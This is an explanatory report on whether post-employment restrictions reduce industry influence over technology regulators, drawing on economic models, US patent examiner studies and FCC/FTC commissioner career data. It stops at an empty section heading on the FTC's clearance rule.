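# Do revolving-door restrictions reduce industry influence over technology regulators?

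## What post-employment restrictions are and how they could work

The revolving door is the movement of people between a government body and the industry it oversees. For example, a telecommunications regulator might leave to run a trade association, or a lawyer from a software company might join a competition authority. Employers in both government and industry value these people's contacts and knowledge of policy and procedure. But an official who wants an industry job may go easy on the industry, and a former official may win favours from old colleagues. Many governments have therefore adopted post-employment restrictions, which are legal or contractual limits on what officials may do after leaving government. Researchers and policymakers disagree about whether these limits change how regulators behave or mostly lead industry to seek influence in other ways.

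The first US conflict-of-interest provision dates from 1872, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* (2019). A 1919 law barred former procurement officials from helping to press claims against the government over contracts that were pending or signed during their service. Congress enacted parts of the current federal statute in 1962 and has amended it several times since.

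### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions differ mainly in how much they forbid.

| Kind | What the former official may not do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on switching sides | Represent a private party in a specific matter they handled in office, sometimes for life | Any job, and any other matter |
| Representation ban | Contact or appear before the former agency for someone else, for a time | Taking the job, and advising the colleagues who do make contact |
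| Employment ban | Work for certain employers at all, for a time | Employers that the ban does not name |
| Permission system | Start a new job before a reviewer has approved it | Whatever the reviewer allows, often with conditions |

A ban on switching sides can be permanent because it is narrow. In US practice, a specific matter usually means one proceeding or transaction between identified parties. An official who worked on one company's merger case can never argue that case for the company, but the ban normally doesn't cover a rule that applies to a whole industry. US federal law relies mostly on bans of this kind and on representation bans for senior staff. Employment bans are less common, but one bars US procurement officials from accepting pay from a contractor for a time if the contract awarded was above a set value. Britain and the European Union institutions rely more on permission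 systems.

People use "cooling-off period" for the duration of any of these restrictions. This causes some confusion, because a one-year ban on contacting a former agency is a much lighter burden than a one-year ban on working in the industry.

### Three routes of influence

Industry can gain from the revolving door in three different ways, and a rule that blocks one may not affect the others.

One is leniency in office, since an official who hopes for an industry job may go easy on the firms that could offer it. The strength of the temptation depends on the official's outside option, the value of the best job available outside government. US federal prosecutors can earn far more at a top law firm. Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, put prosecutors' top salary after ten years' service at about $190,000, against roughly $550,000 for a non-equity partner at such a firm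 and $1.9 million for an equity partner. Some officials make explicit bargains. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the Door Open?*, describe the case of Darleen Druyun, an Air Force procurement official who received a nine-month prison sentence for approving a Boeing contract at inflated prices to improve her chances of a job there. But an official can be lenient without any bargain, and may not even be aware of it.

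Officials can also use their contacts and inside knowledge to help a new employer after they leave, even if they behaved properly in government. A former colleague might take their call, or they might tell the employer which arguments the agency finds persuasive.

The last is the outlook that people bring with them from industry. Someone who has spent a career among bankers may see banking problems as bankers do, which some writers call "epistemic capture". Kubic, Silva and Toynbee (2026) found something like it at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. As one of the researchers explains in the McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, SEC accountants who once worked for a big audit firm were less likely to detect errors in the financial statements of that firm's clients. These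 accountants had no financial stake in the outcome, and the bias faded the longer they worked at the agency.

An employment ban can reduce leniency because it blocks or delays the reward. It also keeps the former official's contacts away from the employers it covers. A representation ban directly restricts the use of those contacts, but it affects leniency only indirectly, by making the former official less useful for a while, so firms may offer less. Neither ban can change the bias of officials who come from industry, because they have it from their first day in government, wherever they go next. Only rules about hiring, or about which cases a new recruit may handle, can address that bias.

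The length of an employment ban also matters. If an industry job pays $100,000 a year more than government work and an official has ten working years left, a one-year ban reduces the gain from moving from $1 million to $900,000. Most of the incentive to move remains, unless the official's contacts and knowledge become outdated so quickly that firms lose interest.

### The capture hypothesis

Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. Most accounts of it start with the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". Firms want things that only a state can give them, such as subsidies, barriers against new rivals and controls on substitute products. In one of his examples, from the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for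 trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

Stigler's theory has little to do with regulators' careers, though. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on his article that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". In his account, political parties supply regulation, and industry gives them votes and resources in return. He mentions jobs only in passing, guessing that so many politicians are lawyers because a law firm is a convenient place to send payment, whereas a physician "would have to be given bribes". He ends by remarking that a different kind of commission would require different political support and a different way of rewarding commissioners. If Stigler is right, much capture happens at the political level, and limits on regulators' later jobs will not undo it.

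Later economists applied the argument to individual officials. The version of the capture hypothesis relevant to post-employment restrictions is that regulators will be lenient if they hope to get an industry job. Brezis and Weiss (1997) described the later job as an implicit bribe, which a firm will offer when its profits from lax regulation exceed the cost of the inflated salary.

No court will enforce a firm's promise to reward leniency, so the firm needs another reason to keep its word once it has the decision it wanted. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) offers an explanation. In its model, a firm repeatedly asks to sell new products. Each product earns the firm G, but with probability q it is unsafe and does damage D, which is larger than G. A different expert at the agency checks each product. An expert who finds evidence of danger can hide it at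 a personal cost c, unless the evidence is impossible to hide, which happens with probability η.

The firm pays up because hiring is public. The next expert can see whether the last lenient one got a good job. If the firm cheats once, later experts stop believing in the reward and report honestly, and the firm loses the approvals it would have gained. From this De Chiara and Schwarz derive the largest salary premium, over the expert's outside option, that a firm can credibly promise:

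δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη)

Here δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to the future. With the paper's illustrative values (q = 0.5, η = 0.8, G = 20 and c = 0.5), a patient firm with δ = 0.9 can credibly promise a premium of about 2.8, far above the 0.5 the expert loses by hiding evidence. At δ = 0.2 it can promise at most about 0.43, so the expert tells the truth.

A secret bribe fails this test because later experts cannot see whether the firm paid it. The firm therefore loses nothing by not paying, and the expert knows this. Paying in advance doesn't help, because an expert who already has the money gains nothing more by hiding evidence. A visible bribe invites an investigation, but a visible job does not, because the firm can always say that it hired the person for their skill. The firm and the expert never need to discuss a deal, since the expert only has to notice what happened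 to predecessors. There may therefore be no agreement for whistleblower protection and similar anti-bribery tools to uncover.

The model implies that the danger is greatest when a long-lived firm deals repeatedly with the same agency. This describes many technology regulators, which constantly deal with a few large companies.

### The schooling hypothesis

Hope of an industry job could instead make regulators work harder or act more strictly to show their skill. If firms want able people, regulating well may be the best way to impress them. This prediction is called the schooling hypothesis, or the human capital hypothesis. The term "schooling" comes from Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), who contrast "regulatory schooling" with a "quid-pro-quo" explanation in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*.

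Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, gives two reasons why a revolving door may benefit the government. Officials who study an industry to make themselves employable also become better at regulating it, and they may regulate more aggressively to show firms their ability. Che also argues that tolerating some collusion can help. An official who hopes to gain by concealing a firm's violations must first find them, so monitoring effort rises. Some of the attempted deals then fall through, and the government learns of violations that a less energetic official would never have found.

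The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Revolving Doors and Corruption* (2014) explains that the benefits Che describes appear only if firms hire former regulators for their skills. If firms hire them for influence over their old agency, officials have no reason to work harder, and the revolving door's effect is generally bad.

Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, reaches a similar conclusion about public utilities through a different argument. A power company that builds a plant cannot undo the investment if the regulator later keeps prices too low to pay for it, so the company builds too little. Salant finds that incentives to invest are minimal when managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together, because neither side can later reward or punish the other. Staggered terms and a revolving door can make this possible. A regulator who may one day work in the industry has a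 reason to treat investment fairly, and the company invests more because it expects this. An outsider would find this hard to distinguish from capture, since in both cases a regulator who may later work in the industry grants the company a comfortable price.

Officials who are strict for the sake of their careers can also do harm. The same blog post compares two critics of the revolving door who wrote within weeks of each other and called for bans for opposite reasons. Chandu Krishnan, a former head of Transparency International UK, thought the hope of industry jobs made officials too soft, and wanted a three-year lobbying ban instead of the one year the law required. Mike Koehler, a law professor, thought it made the prosecutors who enforce the US law against foreign bribery too harsh, because tough enforcement creates work for defence lawyers. He wanted them barred from such work for five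 years.

### What a total ban costs

Che and Salant each give a reason why completely barring officials from later industry jobs can leave the public worse off. In Che's account, the official loses a reason to learn the industry and show competence. In Salant's, the regulator and the company can no longer reward each other's restraint, and investment falls.

De Chiara and Schwarz add the loss of expertise, which may be valuable to the firms that hire former officials. They also propose a conditional ban as a middle course. Only experts who reported evidence against the firm may later join the industry, so an expert who helped the firm can never collect the reward. The results below use their formulas and illustrative values again (D = 30, δ = 0.9, and an extra unit of cost to society for each unit of public money spent on bonuses), and assume that a former official's expertise is worth 2.

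| Policy | Social welfare |
|---|---|
| Open door, if experts were honest anyway | 12.0 |
| Conditional ban | 11.0 |
| Open door, capture tolerated | 10.95 |
| Open door, with bonuses for reporting danger | 10.8 |
| Total ban | 10.0 |

The total ban comes last although it ends capture. If the expertise is worth less than about 1, however, a total ban does better than tolerating capture. The conditional ban beats the total ban as long as the expertise has any value, but it requires decisions that clearly help or hurt a firm. De Chiara and Schwarz think it could work for patent examiners and members of drug advisory committees, and they count the US rule for procurement officials as an existing example. They doubt it could work for prosecutors, because it is hard to tell whether a given sentence was harsh. A conditional ban could also tempt a firm to neglect safety so that experts find problems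 and become available for hire.

De Chiara and Schwarz warn that even under a total ban on industry jobs, officials could join or set up law firms, think tanks or consultancies and collect their reward there. If the ban covers only the firms that an official dealt with, those firms can take turns hiring one another's regulators. Closing off jobs can also make ordinary bribery more attractive. These are forms of displacement, the shift of influence to people, jobs or channels that a restriction does not cover.

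### The policy debate

Reformers mostly want longer and broader restrictions. US Senator Elizabeth Warren has pushed for longer cooling-off periods and wider disclosure. In an exchange on the Global Anticorruption Blog, *Corruption and the Revolving Door* (2014), Dieter Zinnbauer of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, calls for longer cooling-off periods, better enforcement and fewer loopholes rather than an end to the revolving door. Much of his concern is about inequality, because big companies can afford to hire former officials while charities and unions mostly cannot.

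The best-known defence of the revolving door is *Against Being Against the Revolving Door*, by the law professor David Zaring (2013). Zaring argues that critics greatly overstate the harm, that most officials have good reasons to do their jobs well, and that abolishing the revolving door would raise serious legal and even constitutional questions. He followed the careers of 152 prosecutors who worked in the criminal division of the US attorney's office in Manhattan in 2001. He found no statistically significant correlation between later private-sector work and the number of cases they brought, the prison sentences they won, or the publicity they attracted.

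That sample is small and comes from one elite office, so it could easily miss a modest effect. Miller and Curry studied 1,053 federal prosecutors who handled 1,588 corporate cases in 16 districts between 2001 and mid-2025. Companies got a lenient outcome, such as a dismissal or a deferred prosecution, in an estimated 37% of cases when the prosecutor later went straight into private practice, compared with a baseline of 30%. The pattern was clearest when a large law firm defended the company. Miller and Curry make no causal claim, but their setting is a better test of the capture hypothesis than Zaring's, because the firms defending companies are the ones these prosecutors hope to join.

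Recruitment is a concern for both camps. Able people may accept a government salary partly because they expect to earn more later, so a strict ban can shrink the pool of applicants. This concern now extends to the bodies overseeing AI. In 1977 a US Senate committee wrote that "overly stringent restrictions" hurt the government's ability to attract and keep experienced staff. Eckstein and colleagues conclude from a study of 6,430 directors and executives at large US companies that the rules should vary by agency. The theory supports this conclusion, because the effect of a restriction depends largely on whether firms in the industry are paying former officials for skill or for access.

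### Why the effects are hard to measure

Comparing officials who later joined the industry with those who did not can mislead, because researchers learn who belongs in each group only after firms have chosen whom to hire. A company may hire an official who always shared its views and never changed a decision to please it. Ben Lourie, an accounting researcher who studied stock analysts hired by companies they had covered, asked in the Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Stop the ‘Revolving Door’?* (2017), "If your opinion isn't bullish, why would they hire you?" Selection can also make the revolving door look beneficial, because if firms hire the most capable officials, those who later join the industry will look like the best regulators.

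Researchers can correct for part of this, but not for attitudes that no database records. Miller and Curry used each prosecutor's sex, law school, year of qualification, district and period to predict who would leave for private practice, and their result held up when they accounted for that prediction.

Influence is also hard to document. Agencies record the penalties they impose, but rarely the investigations they decide not to open or the phone calls that preceded those decisions. The SEC, for instance, does not publish data on how its lawyers choose or receive cases, so a lawyer with an impressive record may simply have picked easy ones. Even when clients of former officials get better results, it takes a judgement about the right result to tell whether they received favours or what every applicant deserves. Zinnbauer replies that where firms compete for the same contract or grant, an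 unearned advantage is harmful regardless of what the right result was.

None of these comparisons tests a restriction. To test one, researchers need officials who came under a rule and similar officials who did not. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar unaffected group. In a hypothetical example, two states have telecommunications regulators, and State A adopts a two-year employment ban while State B does not. The figures are penalties per year.

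| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (ban) | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| State B (no ban) | 50 | 56 | +6 |

Penalties rose by 12 in State A, but they also rose by 6 in State B, perhaps because complaints went up everywhere. Subtracting State B's increase from State A's gives an estimated effect of 6 extra penalties. Looking only at State A would credit the ban with all 12. Comparing the states only in the later years could make the ban look like a failure, because State A still imposed fewer penalties than State B. A positive estimate like this one fits the capture hypothesis, since officials became stricter once the industry job was out of reach, while a negative one would fit the schooling hypothesis.

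The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the ban, State A would have changed by as much as State B did. If State A passed its ban after a bribery scandal, the scandal alone might have made its regulators stricter. Officials who were planning an industry career might also resign before the ban starts, which would change the average even if nobody who stayed behaved differently. A count of penalties also cannot show whether the companies have meanwhile hired a consultant whom the ban does not cover.

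## US patent examiners and the firms that later hired them

Some of the best evidence that the hope of a future job changes officials' decisions comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). Its examiners decide who gets a patent, which is a temporary right to stop others from making or using an invention. Many examiners later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them, and those examiners to the firms that later hired them. They found that examiners were more lenient toward their future employers. This is the kind of leniency that a post-employment restriction would need to prevent, though the study did not test such a restriction. The figures below come from the paper's July 2024 revision.

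### How examination works

The USPTO sends each application to an art unit, a group of examiners who cover a narrow technology, such as the mechanical parts of disk drives. Within the unit, applications go to examiners more or less at random.

The core of an application is its claims, which define what the patent would stop others from doing. Examiners usually reject some or all of the claims at first, and the applicant then narrows or drops them. This can go on for several rounds, with more fees each time. Almost any applicant could eventually get a patent by narrowing the claims enough. Applicants who give up usually do so because the examiner insisted on claims too narrow to be worth the cost. A lenient examiner can therefore make a patent both more likely and broader.

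Most examiners come straight from university, but even junior ones have great discretion. A supervisor has to review their decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a "rubber stamp". Supervisors have their own cases and incentives to maximise their unit's output, and examiners can submit many decisions at once at the end of a reporting period.

Examiners typically earn between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years at the agency. They can expect $100,000 or more as patent agents, a job that doesn't require a law degree, and up to $160,000 as newly qualified patent attorneys.

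The examiner and the law firm also know each other's identity. The cover sheet on the USPTO's letters shows little besides the examiner's name and the law firm's name and address. When Google applied in 1998 to patent PageRank, the algorithm behind its search engine, the USPTO addressed the cover sheet to the law firm Harrity & Snyder, and Google's name did not appear on it. Law firms can ask to discuss an application with the examiner by phone or in person.

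### Comparing the same examiner across firms

To find out where examiners went, Tabakovic and Wollmann used the USPTO's public list of people licensed to represent patent applicants, which gives each person's employer. Examiners who later left the agency decided about 7% of the applications in the sample, which excludes anyone who spent more than ten years there.

Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, rather than comparing examiners who left with those who stayed. They also accounted for how well each firm did with other examiners. Suppose that examiners grant 63% of applications on average, that one examiner grants 5 percentage points more than that to every firm, and that one law firm's applications are strong enough to do 3 points better than average with any examiner. When this examiner handles this firm's applications, the expected grant rate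 is 71%. If the actual rate is 80%, the other 9 points must come from something specific to that pairing of examiner and firm, or from chance.

Near-random assignment matters because an examiner could otherwise favour a firm by picking its strongest applications from the queue. The firm's grant rate would then be high because its applications deserved patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite Righi and Simcoe, who found that examiners specialise in particular technologies but not in high-value or low-value applications.

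### Grants to future employers

Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points (12.6–17.6%) higher for the firms that later hired them. The lowest estimate comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for differences between examiners and between firms.

Examiners also favour firms that might have hired them. An examiner who wants to move to Chicago can't know which firm there will have a vacancy, so has reason to please several. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted 6.2–11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code (a US postal district) as their eventual employer. The effect was smaller for firms elsewhere in the same city.

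The table expresses these estimates as patents per 100 applications. The average grant rate in the sample is 63%. Examiners who later left grant a slightly higher share of applications from all applicants, and the published percentages imply a baseline rate of about 67% for them.

| Who decides and who files | Patents granted per 100 applications |
|---|---|
| All examiners, all firms | 63 |
| Future leaver, unconnected firm | About 67 |
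| Future leaver, firm in the same ZIP code as the later employer | 72–75 |
| Future leaver, the later employer itself | 76–79 |

So a future employer gets roughly 8 to 12 extra patents per 100 applications.

However, very few applications went to an examiner whom the filing firm later hired. When Tabakovic and Wollmann drop these applications, their sample of 1,023,660 shrinks by only 171. The effect is statistically significant despite this small number, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around the lowest estimate runs from about 3 to 14 percentage points. The direct damage also appears small. An extra 8 to 12 patents per 100 of these applications comes to 14 to 20 patents, out of more than 600,000 granted in the whole sample. Favours to other nearby firms would add to this.

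### Broader and weaker patents

The patents that examiners granted to future employers were also broader. Examination usually adds conditions to a patent's claims, which makes the claims longer and narrows what the patent covers. On average, examination adds about 65 words to the shortest claim that stands on its own, but it added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words when the firm later hired the examiner.

If examiners are lenient toward a firm, some of the patents they grant it should be for weaker inventions. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured patent quality by counting how often later patents cited each one. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations. Citations are a rough measure of quality, since many patents get none and a few get thousands. But the gap is consistent with leniency, and it makes it harder to argue that these firms simply had better applications.

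Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6–9% more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. This may mean that these examiners make better decisions except when a possible employer is involved. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to infer much from this difference but think it should make regulators hesitate before limiting examiners' later careers.

### Other explanations

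An examiner who admires a company might both approve its applications and want to work there, but this is less of a problem here than it would be in most industries, because nearly all the employers are law firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2017) put law firms' share of private-sector hires at over 90% in *Effects of Regulatory Capture*, an earlier version of the paper. They note that an examiner might strongly prefer Google to Apple but is unlikely to have such a strong preference between patent law firms. A taste for one kind of technology can't explain much either, because art units are so narrow.

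If examiners are lenient because they want jobs, they should be most lenient when firms are hiring. Firms hired about three times as many examiners in good years, such as 2005, as in bad ones, such as 2009. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that the extra grant rate for future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 points in weak years. An examiner's personal liking for a firm should not rise and fall with the economy. The estimates for single years must be very noisy because so few applications came from future employers, but the pattern was even clearer for other firms in the same city as the future employer.

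Examiners' decisions might also have led them to want the jobs. An examiner who happens to receive good applications from a firm might approve them, form a high opinion of the firm and then apply to work there. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann used the location of each examiner's university, which shaped job preferences but can't have resulted from patent decisions made years later. Examiners who left tended to take jobs near their old university, and while still at the USPTO they had granted more patents to firms near it.

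Examiners might instead favour firms near their university out of loyalty to the area. Coluccia (2025), in *Gatekeepers of Growth*, found that examiners appointed between 1919 and 1938 granted 14% more patents to inventors from their home regions. But Tabakovic and Wollmann found no such pattern among modern examiners who stayed at the agency. This makes loyalty a less likely explanation, although examiners who plan to move back home may feel more loyal to it than those who don't.

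The university test deserves less weight than the others because its published results table lists 952,162 applications for leavers alone, but leavers decided only about 7% of the roughly one million applications.

Finally, firms might hire examiners who happened to be generous to them. This could explain some of the favour towards the eventual employer, but not the favour towards its neighbours, which did not hire the examiner.

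None of these tests is conclusive, but the capture hypothesis explains the whole pattern better than the alternatives. Tabakovic and Wollmann think that tacit understandings are more likely than explicit deals, and that an examiner may just want to avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for a job.

### How far the findings carry over

The firms that hire examiners are mostly law firms, not the companies that own the patents. This differs from the case of a regulator who hopes to work for the company they oversee. A grant helps the law firm justify its fees and gives its client the patent. A technology company can therefore benefit from the revolving door without hiring any former officials itself.

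The examiners in the study are junior, and each decides many cases alone, with little supervision and almost no public attention. Senior regulators often decide in groups and in public, which makes it harder to do favours unnoticed. But they may have more to gain, since examiners who move to a patent law firm get a much smaller raise than the federal prosecutors Miller and Curry studied could get. Evidence from other agencies is mixed, and research on SEC lawyers and bank examiners has mostly suggested the opposite.

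Tabakovic and Wollmann say their results do not by themselves justify cooling-off periods, which could also hurt recruitment and reduce examiners' effort. They cannot tell from their data whether the gains would outweigh these harms. They add that examiners' leniency toward firms that later hire them may not be the USPTO's most pressing problem, and that firms may hire examiners mainly for other reasons.

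### The rules for departing examiners

Former examiners can join a patent law firm as soon as they leave. The Department of Commerce, which includes the USPTO, summarises the federal rules for staff with base pay below $197,220 in *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026). This group includes the junior examiners in the study. Former staff are permanently banned from switching sides on matters they worked on personally and substantially, and banned for two years on matters that were only under their official responsibility during their last year. Breaking these rules can lead to up to five years in prison.

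Examiners face some further rules because of their work:

- Before representing patent applicants, they must sign an undertaking that repeats these two bans for individual patents and applications, according to the USPTO's *Restrictions on Current and Former Office Employees Regarding Patent Matters*.
- They may not apply for a patent or acquire an interest in one, except by inheritance, until a year after they leave.
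- They may not take a share of fees that their new firm earned by representing clients before the government while they were still in office.

The undertaking was much stricter until July 2004. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), it kept former examiners away from much of the work in their old field. The USPTO's *Changes to Representation of Others* (2004) replaced it with a narrower one.

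| Period | Applications off limits | Behind-the-scenes help |
|---|---|---|
| Until July 2004 | Those pending in the examiner's group during their service, and those filed there within two years of their leaving it, unless the agency gave permission | Forbidden |
| July 2004 to June 2021 | Those the examiner worked on, permanently, and those under their responsibility in their last year, for two years | Forbidden |
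| Since June 2021 | The same | Allowed |

When the USPTO proposed the narrower undertaking, it wanted to keep the ban on behind-the-scenes help. Its *Changes to Representation of Others* (2003) cited a 1971 court case about a former examiner who had handled a patent at the agency and later worked behind the scenes to get it reissued. The agency warned that such conduct can make a patent unenforceable. Its *Changes to Representation of Others* (2021) dropped the ban so that the undertaking would match the federal criminal statute, which allows such help.

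None of the current rules would have stopped the leniency that Tabakovic and Wollmann found. It occurs while the examiner still works for the government, and a firm that already has its patent has little need for the examiner's help with that application. Banning the former examiner from working on it therefore has almost no effect on either of them. The former examiner can start immediately on the firm's other applications, including ones that former colleagues will decide.

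The rule before 2004 might have helped indirectly by making former examiners less useful to law firms for two years. The rule changed during the period the study covers, so a before-and-after comparison is possible in principle. Tabakovic and Wollmann did not attempt one, and their data would not suit it well because the average decision dates from 2011.

The USPTO could bar examiners from joining any firm whose applications they had decided. But the biggest patent law firms each filed more than 10,000 of the applications in the sample, so this ban could easily rule out most of an examiner's obvious employers. The conditional ban that De Chiara and Schwarz propose would be less severe, since it would let examiners join firms they had ruled against. But it would be hard to apply here, because examiners reject most applications at first and may handle several from the same firm. The USPTO would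 have to decide how many final refusals count as ruling against a firm. More careful review of junior examiners' grants would address the leniency directly, without restricting where examiners work later.

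## US communications and competition commissioners

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have regulated technology companies longer than any other US commissions. The FCC, created in 1934, oversees broadcasters, telephone companies and internet providers. The FTC, created in 1914, enforces competition and consumer protection law across much of the economy and has brought privacy cases against companies such as Google and Facebook. The president nominates the commissioners, usually five at each agency, and the Senate confirms them.

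Commissioners vote as a group, so one commissioner's favour to a future employer is less likely to decide a case than a patent examiner's. The evidence on whether commissioners do such favours is older and weaker than the evidence on examiners, and no known study tests whether a post-employment restriction changed decisions at either commission.

### Votes at the FCC

In early 2011 the FCC voted four to one to approve the merger of Comcast, the largest US cable operator, with NBC Universal. Meredith Attwell Baker, a Republican commissioner, voted in favour. A few months later she announced that she was leaving to work for Comcast, as WNYC Studios' *The Revolving Door* recounts. She became the merged company's chief lobbyist, according to Downie's *The FCC's Revolving Door Is Shameless* (2011). The general federal restriction is a one-year ban on representation, which presidential pledges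 have sometimes extended. It does not stop a former commissioner from lobbying Congress.

The merger would have passed without Baker's vote, and she may have supported it on principle. To tell whether commissioners vote out of conviction or as a favour to industry, researchers need to compare many votes by many commissioners. Gormley (1979) and Cohen (1986) are the two classic attempts to do this at the FCC. Three later works each describe the findings of these two studies in a line or two, and the descriptions conflict. The three works are *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025), *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) and *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door between U.S. Regulatory Agencies* (Katic, 2015).

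| Later work | What Gormley found | What Cohen found |
|---|---|---|
| Emery and Faccio | Commissioners from broadcasting favoured broadcasters | Industry background was unimportant |
| Katic | Connected firms benefited | Mixed effects |
| Kalmenovitz and colleagues | No pro-industry bias | No pro-industry bias |

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) offers a fourth, different description, reporting that FCC commissioners who went on to industry jobs gave industry nearly 11% more support in their last year in office. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) quotes this figure without naming the study behind it.

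Some of the conflict may come from mixing up past and future jobs. Emery and Faccio cite Gormley and Cohen on people who moved from industry to the commission, while Dal Bó's figure is for people who moved from the commission to industry. The hope of a future industry job could affect a commissioner's votes even if a past one had no effect.

This doesn't explain the disagreement over Gormley, though. Two of the three later works treat his study as evidence that industry ties helped industry, so the "no bias" description looks doubtful. "Mixed" is probably the safest reading of Cohen. But one-line summaries can't settle the matter, because they leave out how each study selected votes, defined a pro-industry vote, and separated the effect of industry work from that of party.

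The result could easily change depending on which votes a study includes and whether it accounts for party. Most FCC decisions are unanimous, so commissioners with and without industry ties will look much alike in a study of all votes, while a study of split votes will show larger differences but cover only a minority of decisions. Republican commissioners might be both more likely to come from industry and more sceptical of regulation. If so, ignoring party would make their scepticism look like an effect of their old jobs.

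The last-year figure describes a change in the same commissioners' behaviour, so lifelong sympathy for industry can't explain it. But commissioners may face different cases in their last year, and the size of the change is unclear. If a commissioner had sided with industry in half of all votes, "nearly 11%" could mean a rise to about 55% if the figure is a relative increase, or to about 61% if it is in percentage points.

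Katic found a similar pattern at the US Department of Agriculture, whose staff review genetically modified crops. Between 1995 and 2010, seed companies got more favourable treatment while a regulator they would later hire was still in office, and lost that advantage once the regulator had moved. A representation ban would not directly prevent this because, as at the patent office, the benefit came before the regulator left. Companies with poor regulatory records were more likely to make such hires, which makes it harder to argue that they simply had better products. However, a company with unusually bad results might have improved anyway.

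Research since 2020 offers little evidence about commissioners' votes. Pawel Popiel's *Let's Talk about Regulation* (2020), which NewsLab summarises, analysed 7,530 documents by FCC commissioners from 1994 to 2017. Popiel found that revolving-door ties were associated with how often commissioners discussed certain topics, and concluded that industry influences the agenda this way. Such influence could matter a great deal, because a commission can't adopt a rule that nobody proposes. But a commissioner who came from a telecommunications company may discuss its technical problems more often just because they understand them.

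Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that, across US agencies, regulators who had moved through the revolving door enforced more strictly and handled more complex rules than those who had not. This finding is closer to the schooling hypothesis, but it may not hold for the FCC or FTC, where a few dozen commissioners have served in recent decades.

### Where commissioners and senior staff go

The most systematic data on commissioners' careers come from a database that the political scientist David Nixon built. Katic used it to follow 755 commissioners at 17 US agencies from 1887 to 2000, including 74 at the FCC and 75 at the FTC. Across all the agencies, 19% of commissioners went straight to a law or consulting firm (the largest group of employers), 12% to a company they had regulated, and 7% to a lobbying firm. In total, 38% took a first job with a regulated company or a firm that might represent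 one, so a rule that bars work only for regulated companies would not cover most of these moves.

Katic also tested whether employers wanted these commissioners for their expertise, measured by years in office, or their connections, measured by the number of remaining commissioners with whom they had served for at least a year. Each extra year in office raised the odds of joining a regulated company, law firm or consultancy by about 7%. Each extra colleague still in office raised the odds of joining a law firm or consultancy by about 20%.

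The result for connections is fragile. It lost statistical significance when Katic counted colleagues who had served together for at least 30 days, 90 days or three years, instead of one year. Years in office are also an imperfect measure of expertise, because a long-serving commissioner gets to know more people at the agency and in Congress. Employers probably pay for both expertise and connections, but these data can't show how much they pay for each.

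Katic argues that employers value expertise more when it comes from a commission that oversees one industry, like the FCC, than from one that covers many, like the FTC. Years in office had a statistically significant effect only in the single-industry group. But the estimated effect was larger in the multi-industry group, and it was uncertain mainly because that group had only 139 commissioners. The results therefore don't show that companies value FTC experience less.

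More recent counts come mostly from campaign groups that want tighter restrictions:

- Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reported in 2019 that 31 of 41 top FTC officials over about two decades had revolving-door conflicts with companies. These included 6 of 10 Democratic commissioners and 10 of 14 Republicans. All nine directors of the Bureau of Competition, which investigates mergers and monopolies, had conflicts involving the technology sector.
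- The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, obtained records on lawyers who left the same bureau between 2014 and mid-2019. Revolving Door Project's *The Top Revolving Door Jobs for Ex-FTC Lawyers and Economists* (2020) describes a pattern of departures for partnerships at large law firms.
- The Revolving Door Project also reviewed seven former FCC commissioners in 2024 and found that they had gone on to board seats and senior corporate advisory posts.
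- The Center for Responsive Politics, a research group that tracks money in politics, found more than 100 former FCC staff in the private sector. At least half of them were lobbying the agency, according to RCR Wireless' *Career builder* (2007).

The Public Citizen figure includes people who worked for companies before joining the FTC as well as people who did so afterwards, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of officials left for industry. The Center for Responsive Politics' count doesn't show what share of all former FCC staff it covers. The Revolving Door Project's request for FTC records is a better method in principle, because it starts with everyone who left rather than with people already known to have industry jobs.

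None of these counts shows that anyone made a different decision. The obvious private employers for an FTC competition lawyer are mostly firms that defend companies in competition cases, so even a strict enforcer would probably end up at one. The counts do suggest that law firms are an important channel, as they are for patent examiners. Former FCC chair Richard Wiley founded one such firm, Wiley, which the Revolving Door Project describes as specialising in hiring former and future commissioners to defend telecommunications companies.

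A count of corporate jobs can also miss moves to universities. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, also from a campaign group, identified at least six FTC officials who had moved back and forth between the agency and teaching posts at George Mason University's law school. An academic post can be innocent, but someone who holds one can also advise a company.

### The FTC's clearance rule

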